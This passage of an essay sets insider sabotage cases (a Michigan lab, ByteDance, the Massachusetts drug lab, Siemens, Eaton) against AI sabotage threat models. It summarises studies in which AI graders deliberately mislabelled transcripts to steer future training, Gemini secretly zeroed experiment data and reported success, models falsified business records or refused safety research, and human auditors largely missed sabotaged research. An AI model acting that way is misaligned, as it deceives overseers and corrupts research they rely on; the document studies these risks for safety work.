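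The US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in research funded by federal health agencies, published its finding on Bhrigu in the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2011). The office found that he had knowingly tampered with materials for five protein experiments, switched the labels on four dishes of cells, and added ethanol to a colleague's culture liquid to kill the cells. Bhrigu at first denied everything to the university police and admitted the sabotage only when they told him about the video. The office counted the months of subterfuge as an aggravating factor.

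In June 2010, Bhrigu pleaded guilty to malicious destruction of property, a misdemeanour. He received six months of probation and nearly $10,000 in initial fines and costs. The following April, the Office of Research Integrity barred him for three years from federal contracts and grants and from advising the US Public Health Service.

A spokesperson for the office told Waters and Grant that it normally regards the destruction of research materials as a property crime. It took this case because the materials were in Bhrigu's own laboratory and his actions had altered the results. She said senior staff had never seen a case like it. The office classed his acts as data falsification even though he didn't need to write down a false number himself. Ames, who recorded the results, was honest, so a check on the honesty of the person reporting the data would have missed the problem.

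### Disrupted model training at ByteDance

In October 2024, claims spread on Chinese social media that an intern had wrecked AI training at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. According to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, the company confirmed part of the story, saying it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The intern had worked in its commercialisation technology team, which develops advertising technology.

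ByteDance denied most of the rest. It said that online claims about 8,000 GPUs (the processors used to train AI models) and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated (TechNode, 2024). It also said that the incident had not affected its online operations or other commercial projects, and that the intern had never worked for its AI Lab. Some of the claims had already reached the mainstream press. The headline of Rogelberg's (2024) Fortune article, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, presented the $10 million in damage as fact.

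ByteDance's lawsuit suggests a smaller figure. In November, the company asked a court in Beijing's Haidian district for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to another TechNode article (2024). A company suing for damages has little reason to understate its losses, although it may claim only what it thinks it can prove.

The intern was Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University. iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) quotes an internal ByteDance notice from November 2024. According to the notice, he wrote and altered code in June and July to attack his team's training runs because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. People inside ByteDance told iFeng, a Chinese news site, that the company first left the matter to his university, then sued after he repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed other interns,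 and complained to the police about false rumours.

The court awarded ByteDance one-sixteenth of the damages it sought. It ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to Bloomberg, which saw the ruling and whose report is relayed in iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

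Tian now admits part of what the company alleged. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (Yang, 2026) quotes an October 2026 podcast in which he said that another intern had been stopping other people's programs and that the team's leader had done nothing about it. So he had a chatbot write a program to stop or freeze that intern's jobs, and used it about five times over roughly ten days. He rejects the word "poisoning" but says he accepts the compensation the court ordered.

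Within hours of the podcast, five former colleagues published a very different account under their own names. They say the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and affected an image-generation project and a video-generation project. They also say, according to Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), that Tian disguised the damage as random faults and that the team spent months taking turns to look for the cause. They say they caught him in the act on 30 July.

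The colleagues' account deserves some weight because they gave their names and released technical material that others can examine. iFeng checked some of the witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the video project. That supports their claim to have been there, but it doesn't support everything they say happened. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) warns that the timeline is one side's statement and that Tian had not yet responded to its details. It also argues that his explanation cannot be right, because the earlier project used fewer than 100 GPUs when nobody was monopolising the team's computing power. This argument holds only if he attacked that project, which he denies.

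Even Tian's own version would probably be a breach, so the finding of breach does not settle the dispute either. All sides agree that he deliberately interfered with someone else's training runs in the summer of 2024. They disagree about how long the interference lasted, how many people it affected, and whether he only stopped the programs or also corrupted them.

The penalty is also not a reliable guide to how serious the act was. In another recent case, a Beijing court sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, with compensation of about 204,000 yuan, less than half of what Tian owes. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

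### How the two cases fit

| What to record | Michigan | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| What the insider altered | A colleague's cells, culture liquid and protein tests | Colleagues' model training runs |
| The trusted role | Postdoctoral researcher in the same laboratory | Research intern in the same team |
| How long it lasted | Several months | About ten days (Tian), June to July (ByteDance) or March to July (colleagues) |
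| How many people took part | One | One |
| The trigger | Not stated in the federal finding | A dispute over computing resources |
| How it came to light | Video footage, then a confession | Colleagues say they caught him in the act |
| Closest pathway | Targeted sabotage of safety research | Targeted sabotage of safety research |
| Verdict | Loose fit | Loose fit |

Bhrigu damaged research in biology and Tian damaged research in commercial AI development, so neither case can be a direct fit. Both are loose fits, because an experiment is the same kind of target whatever its subject and only the setting has to change. Diffuse sandbagging is a worse match, since a model that sandbags does its own job badly, whereas these men interfered with someone else's.

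Both men also targeted colleagues, and neither made a catastrophe more likely, so Anthropic's definition of sabotage would exclude their actions. This does not change the verdict, but it limits the cases' value as evidence about a misaligned AI system.

A grudge makes sabotage easier to notice because the damage falls on one person. At Michigan, one person had an improbable run of failures and could test whether they followed her to another laboratory. A model sabotaging a line of research to slow it down could spread the damage across everyone working on it, so that no one person's failures would stand out.

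Sabotage is also easier when the motive is a grudge, because any failure is enough to hurt or obstruct a colleague. Someone who wanted a safety experiment to give false reassurance would need a particular wrong answer that looked plausible to people who know the subject. Killing a dish of cells is poor evidence that an insider could produce such a result.

Bhrigu's case also doesn't fully fit the pathway because the pathway describes a few blatant acts, and his, though blatant, went on for months. Tian's own account, of about five interruptions, is closer to the pathway as written. If his colleagues are right, the damage was both sustained and disguised, and the word "few" would have to be removed from the pathway's description.

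The Michigan case is some evidence against the hypothesis that the AI lists leave out slow data corruption. Bhrigu corrupted a colleague's data for months, and the list has a category that covers his method, though not the laboratory setting. Neither case involved collusion, and no one has alleged that either involved a maintenance role.

Monitoring, which Anthropic rates as a moderate safeguard against targeted sabotage, caught the saboteur at Michigan within a day. But it worked because nobody has a good reason to bring a bottle of ethanol to a colleague's cell cultures. Much of what a saboteur might do in computer-based research, such as choosing a weak test or leaving out a result, also happens in honest projects.

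### Testing whether models sabotage research

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has looked for this behaviour directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have since replaced all four with stronger models, so the study is more useful for its method than as a guide to current systems.

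Each model acted as a research assistant inside a leading AI company. A second model played the human user and invented the outputs of the assistant's tools. The researchers varied four features of the task:

- the purpose of the research, which might be to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, or just better at mathematics
- the work itself, such as writing training data or summarising results
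- whether the research would change the assistant itself or some other model
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

The assistant could always have done the work badly, and in the safety scenarios this would usually have left the model under study closer to the assistant's own values. This makes the setting much closer to Anthropic's pathway than either human case is.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some runs, but when people reviewed a sample of them, every one was a false alarm. Ames had made the opposite mistake when she took sabotage for ordinary error.

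Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. A refusal can delay a project, but unlike Bhrigu's secret sabotage of Ames's experiments, it is visible to the researchers, who can give the task to someone else.

The absence of sabotage is reassuring only if the models behaved as they would in real work. A model that recognised the test might have behaved well because of it, as Bhrigu would have. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. When asked directly, both models could tell the sabotage scenarios from records of real use. The researchers also acknowledge that their tests would miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was highly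 confident of escaping detection.

### How well auditors detect sabotaged research

If a model did sabotage research, its developer would at least have a detailed record of what it did. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a record helps. The project came from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. The researchers used a human expert as the saboteur because current models cannot carry out every research task alone and do not appear to sabotage research unprompted.

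The expert investigated each of ten new AI safety questions honestly, then started again with the aim of reaching a different main conclusion. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones, each with the final code, results and report, and logs of file changes and commands. The 25 auditors completed 104 audits. Each auditor received between one and ten records, never two from the same experiment. They had 90 minutes of working time per record, help from AI systems, and unlimited computing power to rerun the code or try new experiments. They knew that any given record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

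Even so, the auditors did little better than guessing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged record expressed more suspicion than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect auditor would score 1. The auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, which is compatible with chance. On average they became slightly more accurate between 30 and 90 minutes, but this improvement was also within the margin of error.

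The auditors also had to say what the saboteur had done. The 12 sabotaged records contained 33 separate acts of sabotage, of which 17 were serious enough to distort the main conclusion. Since several people audited each record, there were 155 opportunities to identify an act. Auditors fully identified the act in 17% of these, partly identified it in 9%, and missed it in 74%. Sixteen of the 33 acts were missed by every auditor who could have identified them.

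In one record, four of the five auditors fully identified a serious act of sabotage and the fifth partly identified it, but all five missed two other serious acts. An investigator who stops at the first convincing explanation could fix that problem and still publish a wrong result.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the study, because real sabotage is presumably much rarer than one project in two. When auditors treated a record as suspect at 54% confidence or above, they flagged 51% of the audits of sabotaged records and 31% of the audits of honest ones. Suppose that a company audits 10,000 projects and 100 of them are sabotaged. At the same rates:

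- sabotaged projects flagged: 100 × 0.51 = 51
- honest projects flagged: 9,900 × 0.31 = 3,069
- share of flagged projects that are sabotaged: 51 ÷ 3,120 ≈ 1.6%

The company would investigate about 60 honest projects for every sabotaged one, and would still miss 49 of the 100 sabotaged projects. Shenoy and colleagues reach the same 1.6% with a threshold of 50%. A lower threshold catches more sabotage but also flags many more honest records. At 30% confidence, auditors flagged sabotage in 82% of the audits of sabotaged records and 73% of the audits of honest ones.

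The best AI auditors probably did better than the human auditors, although the AIs could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the acts of sabotage, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.74 and fully identified 26%. The uncertainty is large enough that their lead might be due to chance. People and models found different problems, so using both should help if someone can tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones.

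Some features of the study made detection harder than it might be in practice. The expert who sabotaged the experiments already knew the honest result, which a real saboteur often would not. The logs left out the expert's private thinking and conversations with coding assistants, whereas a developer can sometimes read a model's reasoning. But the expert usually had to sabotage whatever question came up, and there was some evidence that auditors identified even less of the sabotage when the expert could choose which experiments to attack. One person produced all the sabotage, so another saboteur might be easier or harder to catch.

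The results suggest a weakness in how Anthropic divides research sabotage into many subtle acts and a few blatant ones. Redwood's expert averaged fewer than three acts of sabotage per project, and auditors who had the whole record usually failed to recognise them. Sabotage can evidently be both rare and subtle, and Anthropic's "moderate" rating for monitoring of targeted sabotage looks too generous for that combination.

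Ames learned a good deal by repeating her work in another laboratory, but each auditor saw only one attempt at a given experiment. Two attempts would often have disagreed, since the expert's goal was to change the main conclusion. An AI developer could get a similar comparison by having two researchers work separately on an important question, as long as the second is a person or a model unrelated to the first. If their answers differed, someone would still have to work out which was wrong, but could correct the research record without first proving that the error was deliberate. Proof of intent would matter more in deciding whether to keep using the model.

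## Falsified results at the Massachusetts drug laboratory

Annie Dookhan was a chemist at the Hinton laboratory in Boston, which tested suspected drugs for the police. She joined in 2003 and reported far more results than her colleagues, partly because she reported results for tests she had not done. Her case is an example of slow data corruption, in which an insider falsifies many individual records over months or years while the organisation keeps relying on them.

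### How a false result became a conviction

Most samples were supposed to pass through two chemists. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) describes the procedure:

1. A primary chemist weighed the sample, ran quick preliminary tests and wrote down a provisional identification.
2. The same chemist dissolved a few milligrams of the sample in a small vial.
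3. A second chemist ran the vial through a machine that identifies substances by their chemical pattern, and compared the result with a known drug.
4. If the two results agreed, the evidence office entered the finding in its database and printed a certificate for the court. If they disagreed, the vial went back to the primary chemist.

Dookhan admitted to "dry labbing" for two to three years, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014). She grouped similar-looking samples from different cases, tested a few, and reported results for all of them. Most of her guesses were probably right, since the police usually have some reason to think a substance is a drug. When the machine's result differed from hers, she got the vial back, and she admitted tampering with some vials to make them test positive.

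The second chemist could then confirm a false result in good faith, because the machine tested Dookhan's vial and not the original evidence. The laboratory did not tell the prosecution or the defence about earlier runs that had given a different result. A defendant therefore saw a sworn certificate with two chemists' names on it and had little reason to expect a trial to go well. In a simple possession case, the certificate could be most of the evidence, and many defendants pleaded guilty.

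### Why supervisors accepted her output

In 2005, Dookhan analysed 8,777 samples, or about 35 every working day. The next most productive chemist at the time averaged 3,640 a year. The Inspector General found that Dookhan's work generally included a high number of powders, which take longer to identify than marijuana, so an easy caseload does not explain the difference.

The gap between Dookhan's output and her colleagues' became harder to explain after June 2009, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Melendez-Diaz* that forensic chemists had to testify about their results. Every chemist's output fell as they spent more time in court, but Dookhan's soon recovered. In 2010, she spent more than 200 hours on court appearances and still analysed 6,466 samples, nearly twice as many as anyone else.

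Her supervisors noticed how many samples she reported. Charles Salemi, who managed the laboratory's day-to-day work, considered 150 to 350 samples a month acceptable, and in December 2009 she reported 617. He concluded that she was rushing to please people. He and the other managers also believed she worked extra hours without pay, which made the numbers seem less strange. Salemi suggested putting a senior chemist in her room, but his manager, Julianne Nassif, refused and ordered a review of one month's paperwork instead.

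The reviewers found some missing entries and thought them minor. They did not look at the underlying test data. For one of the samples they reviewed, Dookhan had recorded a positive result for cocaine, two machine runs had then detected none, and a third had produced a strong signal. These results were a good reason to question her, though they do not prove that she tampered with the vial.

Her colleagues were more suspicious. One secretly checked her discarded microscope slides and how much of a testing chemical she used. He took his concerns to the union, where an official warned him against defaming a fellow member. Others discovered that she had forged their initials on laboratory documents. Salemi treated one of these forgeries as another sign of haste.

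Salemi also ran random checks, but in 2009 he rechecked only 61 of the 23,322 samples the laboratory analysed. If 1% of all results were wrong, the chance that 61 randomly chosen samples would include at least one wrong result is 1 − 0.99⁶¹, or about 46%. A single wrong result would probably have looked like an honest mistake. Retesting also cannot expose a guess that was right, so most of her dry labbing would have passed even a much larger check. A better test would have been to secretly include a harmless powder as suspected cocaine and see what she reported.

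In June 2011, an evidence officer noticed that the database, which normally filled in Dookhan's name beside her results, was not doing so. Ninety samples had left the evidence store with no record of a transfer. Managers found blank lines in the logbook where an officer's initials should have been, and by the next day someone had filled them in with the initials of an officer who had not been at work. Nassif moved Dookhan to writing the laboratory's procedures but let her finish the samples she already had. Dookhan later testified in court another 32 times.

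Nassif and her superior told nobody outside the building for more than five months. The Boston Bar Association's *Drug Lab Crisis Task Force Report* (2022) quotes an innocent explanation, that managers "did not appreciate its potential legal significance" and thought the test results were sound. The Inspector General suggests they may have wanted to hide problems before another agency took over the laboratory, or to protect a federal grant. Neither explanation accounts for the failure to retest the samples, although retesting would have shown whether the results were sound.

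The state police took over the laboratory in July 2012. Within days, two employees asked to speak privately with the new director, and Dookhan confessed the following month. She later pleaded guilty to 27 charges, including evidence tampering and perjury, and was sentenced to three to five years in prison.

### Why the damage was so costly to undo

Dookhan told investigators that she might not be able to say which samples she had tested properly. Investigators could not rely on the laboratory's records to find out, because she had written many of them. Only samples that still existed could be retested, and courts often order drugs destroyed once a case is over.

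The Supreme Judicial Court therefore ruled in 2014 that if Dookhan had signed the certificate before a defendant pleaded guilty, courts would presume misconduct in that case without requiring the defendant to prove it. The defendant still had to show a reasonable probability of refusing to plead guilty had the misconduct been known. Courts had to decide this separately in each case, and Dookhan had helped test samples in an estimated 40,000 cases.

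By 2016, prosecutors had identified more than 20,000 defendants who still had convictions in cases where she had tested the drugs. *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), a Supreme Judicial Court decision, describes the attempt to notify them. Prosecutors sent 20,916 letters, and 5,767 came back undelivered. For vacating a conviction, the Spanish translation used a word that refers to vacating a building. Seven weeks later, defendants had filed only 20 motions to reopen their cases.

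The court then ordered prosecutors to drop every case they would not or could not retry. It also required better notices for the remaining defendants and a free lawyer for any who could not afford one. In April 2017, it announced the dismissals in *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017). They totaled 21,587, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts called them the largest single dismissal of convictions in US history, according to CBS News' *Court Formally Tosses Over 21,000 Tainted Drug Cases* (2017).

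Many of the defendants whose cases were dismissed probably did have illegal drugs, so the number of dismissals is not an estimate of how many results were false. Nobody could reliably separate these defendants from those who did not have drugs. Slow corruption is so expensive mainly because an organisation with an unknown number of false records has to doubt the true ones as well, whereas it would know what it had lost if it lost a database. The Massachusetts legislature set aside $30 million for the expected costs to the criminal justice system.

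### Whether this was sabotage

Dookhan does not seem to have wanted to harm the laboratory. JURIST's *Massachusetts Supreme Court dismisses 21,000 drug convictions following chemist misconduct* (2017) gives her motive as improving her productivity and reputation. A saboteur in the ordinary sense wants to cause damage, but Dookhan needed the laboratory to keep running and her reputation there to stay high, so "fraud" may be the more natural word. In the British government's scheme, her conduct also fits better under process corruption, where an employee alters an internal process for personal ends, than under sabotage.

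Her shortcuts also resembled an accepted practice. When the police sent in, say, 100 bags of suspected heroin from one case, chemists often tested some of them and drew conclusions about the rest, sometimes by methods that the Inspector General considered invalid. The New England Innocence Project's *Annie Dookhan is Not the Point* (2014) argues that attention to one "rogue chemist" had distracted people from failings in the laboratory's systems. Those failings help explain why she went undetected for so long, but they do not excuse altering vials and forging initials. The Inspector General found no evidence that any other chemist had falsified results.

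The argument for calling this sabotage depends on what she knew. Her job was to identify what each sample contained, and she knowingly certified results she had not checked. She could understand that a false positive might cause a wrongful conviction without wanting one. This was sabotage in the broad sense because she used her legitimate access to corrupt the laboratory's work, but it remains doubtful that she intended harm.

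Both of Anthropic's definitions would exclude her case because it did not make a later catastrophe more likely, not because of her motive. The February definition covers even inadvertent harm, and the narrower April version still covers the side effects of a misaligned act, which describes her case well.

An AI system could falsify results for a similar reason. If training rewards a model for appearing to finish its work, the model might invent results without aiming to undermine the research. Dookhan's dry labbing was much like the milder faults that Anthropic set aside in its pilot report, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. It became serious because she repeated it thousands of times in records that other people could not easily check, so a mild motive is not good evidence that the harm will be small.

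### How the case fits

| What to record | Massachusetts drug laboratory |
|---|---|
| What the insider altered | Test results, samples, transfer records and equipment checks |
| The trusted role | Chemist, who also reviewed quality control records |
| How long it lasted | Two to three years of dry labbing, by her own account |
| How many people took part | One |
| The trigger | No single event known; she apparently wanted to look productive |
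| How it came to light | Missing transfer records, then colleagues' reports and a confession |
| Closest pathway | Diffuse sandbagging on safety research |
| Verdict | Loose fit |

Dookhan's invented results match "reporting fake data", one of Anthropic's examples of diffuse sandbagging. The coder only has to replace "safety research" with "forensic testing". The altered vials and forged initials match less well. They are closer to targeted sabotage in that anyone who saw Dookhan altering the vials or forging the initials would have recognised misconduct.

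The hypothesis that AI lists omit slow data corruption is therefore wrong as stated, although Anthropic's list includes only a narrow form of it. The list leaves out slow corruption of records such as a factory's safety tests or a hospital's laboratory results. This omission would count against Anthropic's claim to cover most catastrophic risk only if such false records could contribute to a catastrophe. False safety tests at a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses might contribute to one, but false drug tests could not.

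The case gives some support to the idea that the lists neglect maintenance roles. Dookhan helped look after the laboratory's quality control and falsified records of whether the testing machine was working properly. No pathway specifically mentions an insider who corrupts equipment checks. But she did most of the damage through ordinary testing, so this is weaker evidence than a case in which the insider used maintenance work to carry out the sabotage.

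It is not clear that Anthropic's safeguards against diffuse sandbagging would have stopped Dookhan. Anthropic relied more on its model's apparent lack of bad goals than on monitoring. Dookhan's managers similarly relied on their good opinion of her, although they had done much less than Anthropic to test it. Anthropic also took reassurance from human involvement, but this did not help much at the laboratory, because the second person who took part in most tests worked from material that Dookhan had prepared.

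### AI models that mislabel data

AI developers now use models to grade the behaviour of other models. Like a forensic chemist, a grader examines a sample and assigns it to a category, and other people act on the answer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used simulated scenarios to test whether a grader would give a false answer to influence what happened next.

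The researchers used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions were to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others were to help with mass surveillance. The grader had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant", however admirable the refusal. In the standard version of the test, the grader also learned that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave the same way.

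The table gives the share of 90 attempts in which each grader wrongly chose "compliant".

| Grader | Wrong labels in the standard version |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% |

These figures could mean that the Claude models misunderstood the question. To test this, Lynch and colleagues kept the transcripts the same but reversed the consequence, telling the grader that developers would train against transcripts labelled "compliant". The error rate fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8. With no stated consequence, Mythos Preview was wrong 27.8% of the time, often because it reinterpreted a refusal as obedience to some higher rule. Confusion about the question may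 explain some of Mythos Preview's errors, but the stated consequence evidently caused most of them.

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced the Claude models' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%, though several now often refused to give either label. Another version kept the original definition and added a formal option to decline. The Claude models mostly chose to decline, which was honest and made the developer aware of the problem. But Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%.

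The comparison between companies is less reliable than the effect of changing the consequence, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of and did not search as hard for subjects that might tempt other companies' models.

If a grader did this in real training, it would directly fit Anthropic's pathway on poisoning later models' training data. The limit on how much bad data one session can produce, which reassured Anthropic, matters less here because a grader may label many transcripts, and copies with the same preferences would tend to make the same errors without coordinating. The 62.2% error rate for Opus 4.6 is also a sign that the model may be inclined to influence its successors, even though it was protecting refusals that many people would approve of and the training was fictional.

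Another of the study's scenarios is closer to dry labbing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to examine itself. In one run, it secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, let the program finish, and reported success. The team would have believed the experiment had worked, although it had changed nothing. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did. In 12 of its runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test, so it could behave differently in real work.

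Models also falsified ordinary business records, which neither of Anthropic's data pathways covers. In a simulated fraud, a company founder asked for help keeping investors from finding out about a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in one. But the models were mostly doing what a dishonest person asked, so the case would fall outside Anthropic's sabotage assessment anyway.

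## Planted faults at Siemens and Eaton

Dookhan falsified equipment checks alongside her ordinary testing work. David Tinley and Davis Lu planted faults in software that they worked on and their companies relied on. Tinley's faults led Siemens to call him back for repairs, while Lu's locked out his colleagues when Eaton disabled his account.

### Spreadsheets that failed on schedule

Tinley was a contract programmer for the Siemens office in Monroeville, Pennsylvania, for about ten years. He built automated spreadsheets that the office used to manage orders for electrical equipment, according to The Next Web's *Siemens contractor pleads guilty to planting ‘logic bomb’ in spreadsheet software* (2019). From about 2014 until May 2016, he put logic bombs in his programs so that they would malfunction after certain dates. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time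 for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019) adds that Siemens did not know why the programs were failing and needed Tinley to fix them.

Such a fault takes very little code. The program compares today's date with a stored one and works normally until the stored date has passed. Tests run before then find nothing wrong, which is also how the rigged Hot Lotto number generator could pass certification. The programmer can repair the fault by storing a later date, which sets up the next failure. Signorini (2019), in *Harrison City man sentenced to federal prison, probation in ‘logic bomb’ case*, reports that the spreadsheets failed about every three months. At that rate, they could have failed as many as nine times before Siemens found the cause.

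Custom spreadsheets often break for innocent reasons, so another failure was not suspicious in itself. Tinley had also locked his spreadsheets with a password, and Siemens asked him what had gone wrong when they failed. Each successful repair probably made him seem more useful.

He lost this protection in May 2016, when the spreadsheets needed fixing while he was out of town. He gave Siemens staff the password, and they found the logic bombs, according to SecurityWeek. Siemens benefited from his absence by accident, but many banks require employees in sensitive jobs to take a block of leave every year because a fraud that needs regular attention tends to come to light when someone else does the work.

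Tinley pleaded guilty in July 2019 to intentional damage to a protected computer. In December, a judge sentenced him to six months in prison and two years of supervised release, and fined him $7,500. He also had to pay about $42,000 in restitution for Siemens' review of his work, according to Signorini.

Tinley's planted faults created a need for his own services, but his motive is disputed. The prosecution's account suggests that he wanted the repair work, while his lawyer said he was protecting his program and was not after extra pay. His guilty plea does not settle this, because the offence is intentional damage for any reason. Trial software also stops working on a set date, and there would have been nothing wrong with such a limit if Siemens had agreed to it. But a wish to protect the program does not explain why Tinley kept repairing it without telling Siemens what the problem was.

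The U.S. Department of Justice reported that Abdul-Majeed Alani, an American Airlines mechanic, was sentenced to 37 months in prison for tampering in July 2019 with an aircraft part that gives pilots their speed and pitch. According to the Miami Herald, he told investigators he wanted to generate overtime, and he did work overtime on the disabled plane.

### A kill switch tied to one account

Lu was a software developer from 2007 to 2019 at an Ohio company that prosecutors did not name. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) cites local reporting that the company was Eaton, which makes power management equipment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and system access, and he then began to sabotage the company's systems.

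Some of his code kept starting new threads (tasks that a program runs side by side) without ending the old ones, until the server froze or crashed. He also wrote code that deleted his coworkers' profile files. The kill switch would lock everyone out if his own account was no longer enabled in Active Directory, the company's record of who was allowed to log in.

On 4 August 2019, the company's production servers crashed. *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, the U.S. Department of Justice's 2021 announcement of the indictment, says the company found unauthorised code that had sent a server into an endless loop, then found the code that deleted profiles. On 9 September, the company told Lu to hand in his laptop and disabled his account. The kill switch then went off automatically and affected thousands of users around the world.

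The announcement gives no dates for the company's discoveries, but it describes them before the request for the laptop. If the discoveries came first, the company had found some of Lu's sabotage and still triggered the rest five weeks later. The auditors in Redwood's study similarly identified one act of sabotage in a record and missed others.

Lu's job gave him a reason to put code on company servers, so this would not have looked strange. PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* reports that a court filing traced the malicious code to his user ID and to a server only he could access. Having a server to himself made the code harder for colleagues to find, but it also left few other suspects. He even named the kill switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Another program was called "Hakai", Japanese for "destruction", according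 to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*.

On the day he had to return the laptop, Lu deleted encrypted data and ran a command that made it unrecoverable. He had also searched online for ways to hide running programs and delete files quickly. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. He failed to get a new trial (Varona, 2025, *Coder Gets 4 Years For 'Kill Switch' On Ex-Employer's System*), and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

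The indictment listed the company's loss as "at least $5,000", but prosecutors cited hundreds of thousands of dollars at sentencing. The lower figure matches a threshold in American computer crime law, so it was probably a legal minimum, not an early estimate of the damage.

The usual advice to employers is to close a departing employee's account at once, so that the person can't get back in as some saboteurs did in the American study. This advice is sound, but a company that already suspects a developer should first check what depends on the account, because at Eaton closing the account caused the damage.

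Lu's kill switch meant that removing him would harm the company, but it could have protected his job only if the company had known about it beforehand. Nothing in the Justice Department's account suggests that he warned anyone, and a secret penalty could only work as revenge. Terry Childs, a network engineer, made the consequences of removing him plain to his employer. After it put him on leave, he refused to hand over a password for 12 days, and he had set up the system to erase data if anyone else tried to set a new one, according to the ABA Journal. He said at his trial that he was protecting the network's security.

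### Testing the code backdoor pathway

| What to record | Siemens | Eaton |
|---|---|---|
| What the insider altered | Spreadsheets for managing orders | Server code, user profiles and access to the network |
| The trusted role | Contract programmer who built and repaired the spreadsheets | Software developer |
| How long it lasted | About two years | From 2018 to September 2019 |
| How many people took part | One | One |
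| The trigger | Disputed: a wish for repair work or to protect his program | Loss of responsibilities and access |
| How it came to light | Staff opened the spreadsheets while he was away | The company investigated a server crash |
| Closest pathway | Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Code backdoors for later models |
| Verdict | Loose fit | No fit |

Anthropic's pathway on code backdoors seems the obvious match for both cases. Tinley and Lu acted for themselves rather than to help a later model, but the cases would still fit loosely if that were the only difference.

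Neither case fits the backdoor pathway, even loosely, mainly because of how the harm comes about. A backdoor does no damage until someone uses it to gain access or control, whereas the logic bombs and the kill switch did their damage automatically and gave nobody a way in. Tinley arguably gained a kind of control over the spreadsheets, since they would soon stop working without him, but a definition of "backdoor" that included this would also include almost any fault that only its author can repair.

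Tinley's case fits diffuse sandbagging better. He did his own job worse than he could have, and each failure looked like an ordinary bug. "Buggy code" is one of Anthropic's examples, which differs only in that the work is safety research rather than order processing. The match is imperfect because anyone who read Tinley's code could find the logic bomb, whereas a sandbagging model's mistakes might look innocent even on close inspection. The faults also gave Siemens a reason to keep bringing Tinley back, a benefit to the saboteur that the pathway leaves out. A misaligned model could similarly keep access to a system that its developer would otherwise have closed to it.

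Lu's case fits none of the eight pathways. He did not corrupt research or training data, copy anything out of the company, or try to influence a decision. Anthropic's general definition of sabotage includes tampering with an organisation's systems, but no pathway covers an insider who crashes those systems or sets them to fail if the insider is removed.

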